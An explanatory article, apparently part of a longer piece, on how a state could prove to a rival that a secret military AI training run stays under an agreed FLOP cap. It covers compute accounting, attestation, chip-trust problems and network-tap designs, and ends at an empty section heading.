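# Proving that a classified AI training run stays under agreed limits without disclosing it

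## What a state with a secret training run is asked to prove

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. This is hard to do for a secret AI training run. Suppose several states agree to limit the computing power used to train any one AI model. One of them then trains a model for its armed forces in a classified data centre. It announces that the run stayed under the limit but shows nobody the building, the data or the model. A rival signatory has to decide whether to believe the announcement. The secrecy may hide ordinary military business or a breach, and the two look much alike from outside.

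Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) applies these terms to agreements about AI. Here, the Prover state runs the secret training and wants its rival, the Verifier state, to believe that the run stays under the agreed compute cap.

No compute cap binds any state today. Harack treats an AI treaty between the United States and China as hypothetical, and it remains so despite current talks between the two governments. There are designs for checking such a cap, and a few pilots test parts of them under much friendlier conditions.

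### Training, chips and FLOP

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, and a program that computes with them. Training sets the weights. For example, the program predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the next prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, which leaves the weights unchanged. The difference matters to a military because a model trained on a secret report may keep parts of it in its weights, and anyone who copies the weights copies those parts too, while a model that only reads the report during inference keeps no trace of it in its weights.

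Both kinds of work run on AI chips, processors that do large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Developers connect thousands of these chips with fast cables to form a cluster that can work on a single model. Because the same chips can do either kind of work, a rival cannot tell by counting them whether they are being used for training or inference.

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. An invented cluster makes the counting concrete. It has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and in practice training gets about 40% of the rated speed out of them. The Prover state says that its run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is then

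10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Let the cap stand at 10²⁶ FLOP, so that the declared run used about a third of what the agreement allows.

An engineer can reach the same total from the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one), about two for the prediction and four for the correction. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 14.4 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a military would rather keep both inputs secret. The hardware calculation needs only the number of chips, their speed and the running time, which is a large part of why a cap in FLOP looks checkable.

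Even at its full rated speed for the number format in use (chips work faster with less precise numbers), the example cluster could do at most 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is still under the cap. If the Verifier state were sure of the chip count, the speed and the dates, it would not need to learn anything about the model, but it is sure of none of them. At the pace assumed in the example, the cluster would cross the cap after about 290 days, and a cluster of 29,000 chips would cross it within the declared 100.

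The rival fears a capable weapon, but the limits apply to computing power, mainly because capability is so hard to check from outside. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, judges that present techniques for looking inside a model are too weak to verify its workings to another party. Computing power is easier to check. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips that supply it fill large buildings and can be counted, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A FLOP count is still only a stand-in for capability, because a better training method produces a stronger model from the same total.

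### Hashes, signatures and attestation

Three tools from cryptography recur in nearly every proposal. The first is the hash, a short string, typically 64 characters, that a standard function computes from a file of any length. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to construct a second file with the same string. So the Prover state can hand over the hash of a secret record today, and if it ever shows the record, the Verifier state can recompute the hash to check whether the record has been altered since. If the record is very short (a single FLOP total, for instance), a rival can hash every plausible value until one matches, so the Prover adds a long random number to the record before hashing it.

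A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The holder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that this key signed exactly this message, but not whether the message is true.

Attestation combines hashes and digital signatures to produce a statement of what software ran on which device. The manufacturer builds a private key into a chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it loads. The Verifier state sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. The fresh number prevents the Prover state from replaying an old answer. The Verifier state then compares the hash with that of a program it has already examined.

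All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip, but the chip is in a building owned by the state under suspicion. If that state extracts the key, it can sign whatever it likes. Attestation is already part of confidential computing, a commercial feature of recent chips, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, that protects data while it is being used. Harack thinks the feature is good enough for commercial models, but notes that its makers did not design it to withstand a great power, and says it may be "foolhardy" to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

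Harack describes a pilot in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data without showing one another the data. The pilot demonstrated checking without disclosure, but the participants had good reason to want it to work, and none of them was trying to hide a training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether special hardware could make such checks possible between rival states. The most optimistic experts estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

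### How realistic the case is

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing how to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, such models could process classified material but could not be trained on it. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained on the secret data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a security clearance. A trial on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would come first.

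Much of what followed concerns how AI is used. In May the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reported that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' models, after a dispute over contract terms. Even if a rival had a good idea of what ran on those networks in the spring, its information was out of date by the autumn.

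The United States is also gaining places to train AI in secret. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a plan for high-security advanced AI computing facilities and allowed agencies to develop AI themselves where commercial products are inadequate. At the end of July, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a planned classified cloud for American defence and intelligence agencies, intended partly for training and fine-tuning models. It is to run inside the sealed facilities where the agencies store and analyse classified intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Amazon also offers defence contractors a classified cloud and mentions training on sensitive operational information as a reason to want one.

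None of these announcements confirms that a model has yet learned from classified data. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's special version of ChatGPT for unclassified work does not use the data it handles for training. The plan also differs from the example cluster because it starts from a finished commercial model and trains it further, which normally takes a small fraction of the original FLOP. The Pentagon has not announced a run that is secret from beginning to end and anywhere near a cap in size, though the memorandum would allow one. Nearly all of this evidence is American, probably because the United States publishes so much, so the imbalance is weak evidence about who else trains in secret.

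The rival's suspicion already exists. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the memorandum from Fudan University, notes that the memorandum's classified annex makes it hard for outsiders to judge how American rules on autonomous weapons will change. It adds that competitors see little of one another's military AI, and that one country's acceleration is likely to push others to catch up. This pressure can arise even if no country has broken a promise.

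### What one side hides and the other wants to know

One thing the Prover state wants to hide is what the model is for. For example, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers between the Pentagon and four AI companies, which the outlet sued for. The contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, but the government blacked out its descriptions of products it later added to the order. In a February 2026 OpenAI amendment, it blacked out the entire section on oversight of the system.

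The training data also need protection, because surveillance reports and battlefield assessments show whom a state watches and how well. The weights need at least as much protection, since anyone who copies them has a working model and perhaps some of the secrets it learned from. Training methods are valuable both to the military and to the company that supplied them. The cluster's location would help a saboteur or a missile planner, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic information. Finally, the state needs to hide vulnerabilities in the building's equipment and in the model. For example, an enemy that learns which vehicles a targeting model fails to recognise knows how to disguise its own.

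The cap, however, entitles the Verifier state to rather little information. It needs the run's FLOP total and grounds to think that the records behind the total are genuine, that they cover every chip in the cluster, and that no second run is under way at an undeclared site. It would like to know the rest as well. The same American memorandum that orders secure facilities also tells the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on threatening foreign AI, so the United States would be guarding its own secrets while seeking those of others, and presumably any rival of its size would do the same. The Verifier state has secrets too. It will not want to reveal how much it already knows from satellites and intercepted signals, and Harack adds that its tests of a model may contain dangerous knowledge, or may lose their value once the Prover state can prepare for them.

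A rival believes a state's claim only as far as it can check the claim against facts the state cannot fake, and in a classified run the state controls nearly all of those facts. Each fact the state releases for checking also helps hostile intelligence services, so proof conflicts with secrecy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses this conflict as the "transparency-security tradeoff".

### Four means and one question

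The Prover state can work with four means:

- hardware that reports on its own use, through attestation or through sensors on cables and power lines;
- sealed logs, records of chip use that it keeps secret but whose hashes it hands over in advance;
- outside inspectors, whom it admits under agreed rules about what they may see;
- costly signals, burdens that an honest state can afford and a cheating one would not choose.

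A military will find some versions harder to accept than others. The American memorandum, for instance, requires that no adversary be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend. A meter that only measures might be acceptable under that rule, but a device that halts the chips at the cap, which some designers of verification hardware have in mind, almost certainly would not be.

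The value of any of these as evidence depends on how hard it would be for a state that had broken the cap to produce the same thing. A press release fails this test because a state can easily lie in one. Suppose instead that all 10,000 chips in the example cluster attest to their software and sign their logs, and that the logs add up to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state that did extra training on those chips would have had to extract their keys or tamper with the counting, which is difficult and which an inspector might discover. But a state that did the extra training on another 20,000 chips in an undeclared building could hand over exactly the same logs, and they would all be accurate.

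## Writing the promise as claims that can be checked

A state can hand over accurate logs and still have broken its promise, because "we stay under the limit" contains several claims and the logs support only some of them. Negotiators have to write out each claim so that the Verifier state knows what evidence would count against it. They also have to define the limit precisely enough that both sides would measure a given run the same way.

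### A larger example cluster

From here on, the invented Prover state has 20,000 chips, twice as many as before. They are the same chips, with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, of which training uses 40%, or 4 × 10¹⁴. In a day the cluster does

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

At that pace it reaches the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days, and it could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ in a year. The state declares a single training run of 100 days, which now comes to 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and says it used the chips for inference during the other 265 days of the year. These figures are illustrative, but the chip is close to Nvidia's H100, which is rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers.

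### Four claims inside one promise

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split a promise of this sort into four claims, which they call subgoals. They started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which asks whether a state's nuclear declaration is correct and whether it is complete. For the example cluster, the claims are:

- The declared uses are what the state says they are (subgoal 1.A). The 100-day run really took 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inference really was inference.
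- The declared uses obey the rule (1.B). Under the agreed way of counting, the run's total is below 10²⁶.
- The declared data centre did nothing else on a large scale (2.A).
- The state has no other large cluster, in a hidden building or scattered over many small ones (2.B).

If all four are true, the state cannot have broken the cap with a large run, meaning one that uses thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues exclude smaller runs, partly because checks that rely on samples and estimates may not distinguish a small violation from noise.

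The closer the declared run is to the cap, the less unexplained use it would take to break it. In the example, 45 more days of training would carry the declared model past 10²⁶, so the Verifier state needs a convincing account of at least 220 of the 265 days of inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre would have to make its case. The data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let the other side check it, and show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The example cluster has about 175 million chip-hours in a year, and 21 million unexplained ones would be enough to break the cap.

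A cheat needs only one of the four claims to be false, and will choose the one where it is least likely to get caught. Suppose the Verifier state would detect a false report about a declared run 95% of the time, unexplained use of declared chips 90% of the time, and a hidden site 30% of the time. A rational cheat builds the hidden site, so the Verifier state's real chance of catching it is 30%, and better checks on the declared run would not raise that chance. Baker and colleagues add that a hidden site may cost so much that the cheat accepts a riskier route. The cheat may also combine small violations that each look harmless alone, such as 25 days of unexplained use at the declared site and the equivalent of 20 days elsewhere. As a buffer against such combinations, they suggest that the Verifier state could tolerate only half as much under each claim as it would tolerate overall.

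Research has not concentrated on the weakest claim. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight proposed agreements and found more attention to chips already being monitored than to hidden ones, although they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Technical work leans the same way. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses the same four subgoals and offers raw evidence about what a declared cluster did, but does not cover undeclared computing power.

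How much work it takes to check each claim depends on how the rule is worded. If the agreement limited only how many chips a state may own, the Verifier state could take a declaration of ownership and look for undeclared clusters, without checking what any chip was doing. A cap on training requires more checking, though Baker and colleagues point out that the Verifier state need not check the details of other work if it can establish that it was not training.

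### What counts towards the cap

Developers train a modern model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as classified reports. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Developers also use models to write artificial examples, called synthetic data, and then train the same model or another one on them.

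The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts any computation that optimises a model's weights, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025) are broader than the treaty. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, including the computing used to generate synthetic data, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. If it merges two models, the training of both counts.

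Counting synthetic data toward the cap makes compliance much harder to check, because generating the data is inference. Under a narrow definition of training, the Verifier state needs to know only that the chips were not adjusting weights during the 265 days. If synthetic data count, it also needs to know what the inference was for, which a military will be very reluctant to explain. But if they don't count, the state being checked could use all of its inference compute to produce material for the next training run. At the example's pace, 265 days of inference come to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the cap.

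The Commission also lets developers leave out tests of a finished model and exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. They may also leave out the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. These exclusions make sense for a company that wants to follow the law, but a state that wants to cheat could use them to disguise forbidden work. It could describe a 60-day run as a failed experiment, and the Verifier state would have to find out what happened to the resulting weights.

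The Commission also excludes operations that chips repeat to save memory. During training, a chip often discards intermediate results and computes them again later, so an accurate count of everything the chips did would exceed the legal total. Rivals making an agreement would probably find it simpler to count every operation and set the cap a little higher.

The Pentagon plans to train copies of commercial models on classified data, so an agreement must specify whether the earlier training counts toward the cap. If it does, and a company has already used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the model, the military has 10²⁵ left, about two weeks on the example cluster. It would also have to prove the company's figure. Scher and colleagues instead set a separate limit for further training of models that existed before the agreement, at a tenth of the limit for new ones (10²³ FLOP against 10²⁴). They do so because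 many such models are already public, and although nobody can prevent their use, an agreement might prevent large modifications.

Even a careful definition leaves ways to get more ability out of the same total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated the savings from published experiments whose designers had not explicitly set out to measure them:

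- Distillation and related ways of reusing an older model can cut the training compute by up to about ten times.
- Enlarging a trained model and continuing from there, instead of starting afresh, saves between 20% and 76%.
- Spending 100 to 1,000 times more computing on inference can replace roughly a hundredfold difference in training.

If the tenfold saving held in full, the declared run of 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a model that would otherwise take 6.9 × 10²⁶. The state would need a suitable older model to learn from, but it may well have one from before the agreement, or from a company. Trading training for inference is harder to prevent, because it happens after training has ended. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold applies to training compute, and none imposes a duty on inference. A state could therefore keep to the cap and let its model work much longer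 on each question.

Nobody has tested any of these definitions against a state that wanted to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. The EU's AI Act also exempts military systems.

### Over what period

If the cap applies to each training run, the Prover state can stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save the weights, and call the continuation a new run. The obvious fix is to count all the compute that went into a model, across every run. But the Verifier state then has to track each model's history, including which older weights it started from, and so learns more about the programme.

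An annual cap on all of a state's training avoids that. The Verifier state needs only one total, and if the stock of chips is small enough, it needs no report of their use. At 40% of their rated speed, about 7,900 of the example's chips would take a full year to reach 10²⁶. Even at full speed, 3,100 chips could not reach that in a year, so a state could prove compliance by proving it had no more than 3,100. However, a run that straddles the new year can put twice the annual cap into one model. An annual cap is also stricter than a per-model cap for a state that wants several models. Under a per-model cap of 10²⁶, the example cluster could train two models to the limit in a year, with time left over.

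Koopmanschap and Barten mention a further option, a limit on processing speed, in FLOP per second, which applies to the equipment whatever it is doing. In Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, the United States required reporting of clusters able to do more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The example cluster is rated at 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of that threshold, and could still pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months. A speed limit therefore has to be very low to prevent long runs on modest clusters.

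The examples below assume the stricter reading, in which the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP covers all the compute that went into a single model and does not reset when a new run or a new year begins.

### Utilisation and numerical precision

With 10,000 chips, the Verifier state did not need to know how efficiently the cluster ran, because 100 days at full rated speed would have stayed below the cap. With 20,000 chips, 100 days at full speed gives 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the declaration depends on the claim that training used only 40% of that, a share engineers call the utilisation. Baker and colleagues report utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and there is no simple way to measure it from outside.

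Numerical precision matters about as much, because chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and the H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The table shows how many days the example cluster needs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if every operation counts as one, whatever its format.

| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 289 days | 145 days |
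| 40% | 145 days | 72 days |
| 60% | 96 days | 48 days |

If the declared run secretly used 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, it did 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its 100 days. That exceeds the cap, but whether it is a legal breach depends on how the agreement defines a FLOP. The Commission counts all operations equally. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit work gets no discount and 32-bit work counts extra. Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, that would exclude most of the arithmetic in a modern training run, which uses shorter numbers. Discounting 8-bit work would also be a mistake if developers can train equally good models with it, because the same cap would then allow about twice as much useful training.

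The parties also need to agree on a margin of error. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. With that tolerance, a declared 6.9 × 10²⁵ could be as much as 9 × 10²⁵, which is still under the cap. If the declared figure is above about 7.7 × 10²⁵, the true figure might be over the cap. A state that wants its claim believed should therefore stay well below the limit.

### Why a fixed cap becomes looser

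Because training methods keep improving, a cap that stays at 10²⁶ FLOP permits stronger models each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a run at the cap would match one that takes 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the example cluster reaches in 18 days. A hidden site would need only about 1,000 chips, instead of 7,900, to reach the lower cap in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller sites to be much harder to find.

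Fixed numerical limits go out of date quickly even where rivals are not involved. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and the Commission had not committed to updating it despite pressure from experts and governments.

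Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets the limit slightly below the training compute of leading models in 2025, to leave some room for better methods. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. That restriction is hard to apply to a military programme, because outsiders may be unable to detect an improvement in a secret method. A rival would then know the cap and the FLOP total, but not how capable a model trained with that much compute would be. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, and see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models while states prepare defences.

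### What each disclosure gives away

The Prover state can support its claims with four kinds of information, which the table lists from least to most revealing about its military. The ranking is a judgement and covers only capability.

| Disclosure | What the Verifier state can check | What it learns about military capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most the cluster could have done in a given time | The scale of the effort and of future runs, but not how much of it is military |
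| Total FLOP of the run | Whether the declared total is under the cap | A rough idea of the model's general ability, if the training methods were ordinary |
| Type of workload over time | Whether time declared as inference could hide training | When a model entered service and how heavily the forces use it |
| Code and training data | Whether the count is right, step by step | Methods, intelligence sources, likely targets and possible weaknesses |

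Baker and colleagues also judge that declaring which chips a state owns is less sensitive than declaring what the chips do. An enemy could use the locations for targeting, but the researchers note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and would be updated at least every 90 days.

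A FLOP total does not by itself reveal a model's size or how much data it was trained on. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so a total of 6.9 × 10²⁵ fits a model with 400 billion weights trained on 28.8 trillion tokens, or one with 800 billion weights trained on 14.4 trillion. The state can also withhold the total and let trusted equipment report only that it is under the cap.

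A record of workload types is more dangerous, even if it omits their content. If inference doubles in the week before a military operation, a rival that sees the record promptly gets a warning, and one that sees it months later still learns how much the planners rely on the model. Coarser or delayed reports would reduce the damage, but they would also make it easier to hide training.

Inspecting the code and data would settle the most questions. Scher and colleagues would require this for every run above 10²² FLOP, with supervised access and protection against copying. A military is unlikely to agree to that for a classified run. Baker and colleagues would instead have machines examine the code and data and release only a small result, which could be as little as a yes or no.

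The claims about computing power don't establish what a model is for. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this problem with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. An AI model emits no comparable signal, and a civilian model can look just like a military one.

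Ability is only slightly easier to infer. Baker and colleagues point out that narrow military applications may need only small models. A system that picks targets for drones might take a thousandth of the compute allowed under the cap, so the Prover state could build it openly without breaking the agreement. A general model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would violate the agreement even if it only translated maintenance manuals.

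## Measuring how the declared chips are used

The Verifier state needs to confirm that the example cluster's 100-day run took about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the chips did inference on at least 220 of the other 265 days. The evidence can come from the chips, which can count their operations and sign the result, or from instruments on the cables and power lines around them. The chips' records are more detailed, but they come from hardware that the state being checked owns and that its industry may have designed. The Verifier can trust outside instruments more easily, though they measure less precisely.

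### What a chip can record about its own work

When a chip with secure boot starts up, it checks the signature on its system software, the low-level programs that control everything else it does, and will not run any version that an authorised party has not approved. If the approved version always records the chip's work, the Prover state cannot secretly turn the recording off. Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as the only essential feature for on-chip verification. A protected enclave would also help, because it runs a program in isolation so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter the data inside. Confidential computing, a commercial feature of recent chips, relies on such enclaves.

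These features could produce workload certificates, which are signed statements of how a chip arrived at a result. In the example cluster, the system software might write a log entry every hour with the number of operations, a hash of the code, and hashes of the weights at the start and end of the hour. The chip would sign each entry. The operation counts from the 100-day run should add up to 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the entries from the other 265 days, the two weight hashes should match, because inference doesn't change the weights. If the software numbers the entries, a missing one leaves a gap in the numbering.

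A limited open-source version of such certificates exists. Baker and colleagues say it is harder to make the software recognise weights and data that an operator has disguised. For example, a cheating operator might label a second set of weights in memory as ordinary working data.

Counting the operations also needs better hardware than today's. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory use, data traffic and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 taxonomy, describes reusing them as the cheapest option and the least secure against cheating, because Nvidia built them for debugging and software on the machine can access them. One alternative spreads about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. This design stops the chip working when its allowance runs out, so a military would want a version that only counts.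 Another alternative puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it handles everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has measured how much this setup would slow the chip down.

The taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. These are the ratings that matter for measuring chip use:

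| Mechanism | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power metering to detect large clusters | Currently deployable |
| Power metering to tell AI training from other work | Near-term, combined with other signals |
| Remote attestation with today's commercial enclaves | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that could withstand a great power | Requires research and development |
| Enclaves that attest what a whole training run did | Requires research and development |
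| FLOP counters built into the chip for verification | Requires research and development |

The taxonomy cites an estimate that developing the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. It gives enclaves a low rating partly because, according to the older work it relies on, an enclave could cover only one AI chip. Nvidia had said it might lift this restriction in its next generation of chips. Even without the restriction, the Verifier state would need consistent reports from 20,000 chips and from the ordinary processors that control them.

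### Getting a report out of a disconnected site

A classified cluster probably has no connection to the outside world, but attestation requires sending in the Verifier state's random number and sending out the chip's signed report.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a pair of one-way optical links that could carry such messages. On the inbound link, the Verifier's end has a laser but no light sensor, and the other end has a sensor but no laser, so data cannot travel back. The Prover state can also monitor the fibre for light going the wrong way. On the outbound link, the Prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light with its own timing. This removes any information hidden in the timing or shape of the original pulses. Because the Verifier state has no reason to trust that equipment, it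 receives a copy of what was sent and compares it with the original.

The draft uses these links for hashes and audit requests, but signed chip reports are small enough to send over them too. It does not settle who would be at the far end, but suggests a representative of the Verifier state in or near the building.

Many militaries would refuse even a one-way cable to a foreign government. A courier could do the same job more slowly, since a hash is only 64 characters long. But a slow exchange makes it easier for the Prover state to lie about where its chips are. Attestation identifies a chip without showing its location, so the Prover state could pass the random number to a registered chip in another building. Over a live connection, the Verifier state could time the answer and calculate the farthest away the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. That timing would also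 help the Verifier state locate a secret data centre, which the Prover state may want to prevent.

### Who made the chip and who holds its keys

Because the manufacturer supplies the attestation keys, the Verifier state has to trust that the manufacturer kept no copies and vouched only for real chips. A manufacturer working with its government could vouch for a key stored in an ordinary computer. That computer could then produce validly signed but false logs showing permitted work, while the chip they supposedly came from was doing something else.

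Suppose the United States is the Prover state and uses chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. China would have to believe that the US government had not obtained the keys from an American company or a close partner's factory. If China were the Prover and used Huawei's chips, the United States would have the same doubt about the Chinese government. If a Chinese cluster ran on American chips, China would have to worry that the chips contained a hidden function to leak data or shut the cluster down. In each case, at least one side depends on the other's industry.

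Control over the system software raises a similar problem. The chip's vendor normally decides which versions secure boot will accept. Baker and colleagues suggest the parties might be able to transfer this power to the Verifier state. But then a military could not install a security fix on its own cluster until its rival signed it. The American memorandum on military AI rules out letting an adversary degrade a system the armed forces depend on, and letting a rival block security fixes comes close to that.

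Examining the chips would remove some of the doubt if it could find every fault. *Verifiable semiconductor manufacturing*, published in April 2026 by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at Oxford, surveys checks during chip design and production. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that the survey concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could hide a fault in a component design bought from another company, or swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging. It could also change the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, which adds no visible part and is nearly impossible to detect with an electron microscope. Nobody can repair any of these faults once the chip is in use.

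*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* reports that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft recommends that the field give up on shared trusted processors for AI and work around the problem.

A chip that leaves the factory in perfect order still spends years in the suspect's building, and people with physical access to the hardware have broken protected enclaves. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these security features. If the flaw is in the silicon, replacing the chip may be the only fix. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per H100, replacing the example cluster's chips would cost $600 million.

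To break the cap with undeclared training, the Prover state would have to falsify the reports of about 3,400 chips for all 265 days, or of the whole cluster for 45 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a great power could not plausibly open and alter thousands of chips one by one. The paper's approach requires only that an attack leave traces an inspector can find, which is easier than making a chip that nobody can break. This argument holds for a state that tampers with finished chips, but not for a manufacturer that builds the same flaw into every chip or hands over its signing key. A rival has most reason to fear such a manufacturer when the Prover state's own industry supplied the hardware.

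### Taps on the cables

If the Verifier state does not trust the chip, it can try to check the chip's work with separate equipment. The parties could add this equipment to existing clusters, choose its suppliers for security and keep its design simple. But the Prover state would then have a foreign device inside a secret data centre, and would need to be sure that the device is not spying. The Verifier state would need to be sure that the Prover has not tampered with it.

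The Secure Gateway Device, a design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, is meant to satisfy both sides. It sits where traffic enters and leaves the data centre, and a large site would need several. Networks send data in small blocks called packets, each with a header that says where it is going. The device handles outgoing packets as follows:

1. The two states generate random numbers together in advance. Each picks a number, hands over a hash of it, and reveals the number only when it has the other side's hash. The device combines the two numbers. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number.
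2. The device overwrites the parts of the header that a sender can fill in freely. A computer that chose between port 5000 and port 5001 for each connection could send one secret bit every time, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The joint random numbers replace these choices, and a table inside the device makes sure that replies still reach the right computer.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
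4. A processor that the Verifier state trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets. The hashes go to the Verifier state over their own fibre, and nothing else does.
5. Passive splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The Prover state recomputes the hashes to confirm that no other information left the building. Its own equipment re-times the hashes on their way out, and the Verifier state's processor checks that they were not altered.

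A passive splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which divide a beam of light without any electronics. Both sides can inspect it, and it has no software where something could be hidden. Each side needs to trust only its own processors. The hashes bind the Prover state to a record of its traffic, which the Verifier state can later challenge.

The device exists only as a design. Its inventors expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Companies and laboratories have separately built main parts that run at full speed, for uses including stock exchanges and military networks, but nobody has shown that the complete device can resist a state trying to defeat it.

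### What still leaks, and what a training cluster conceals

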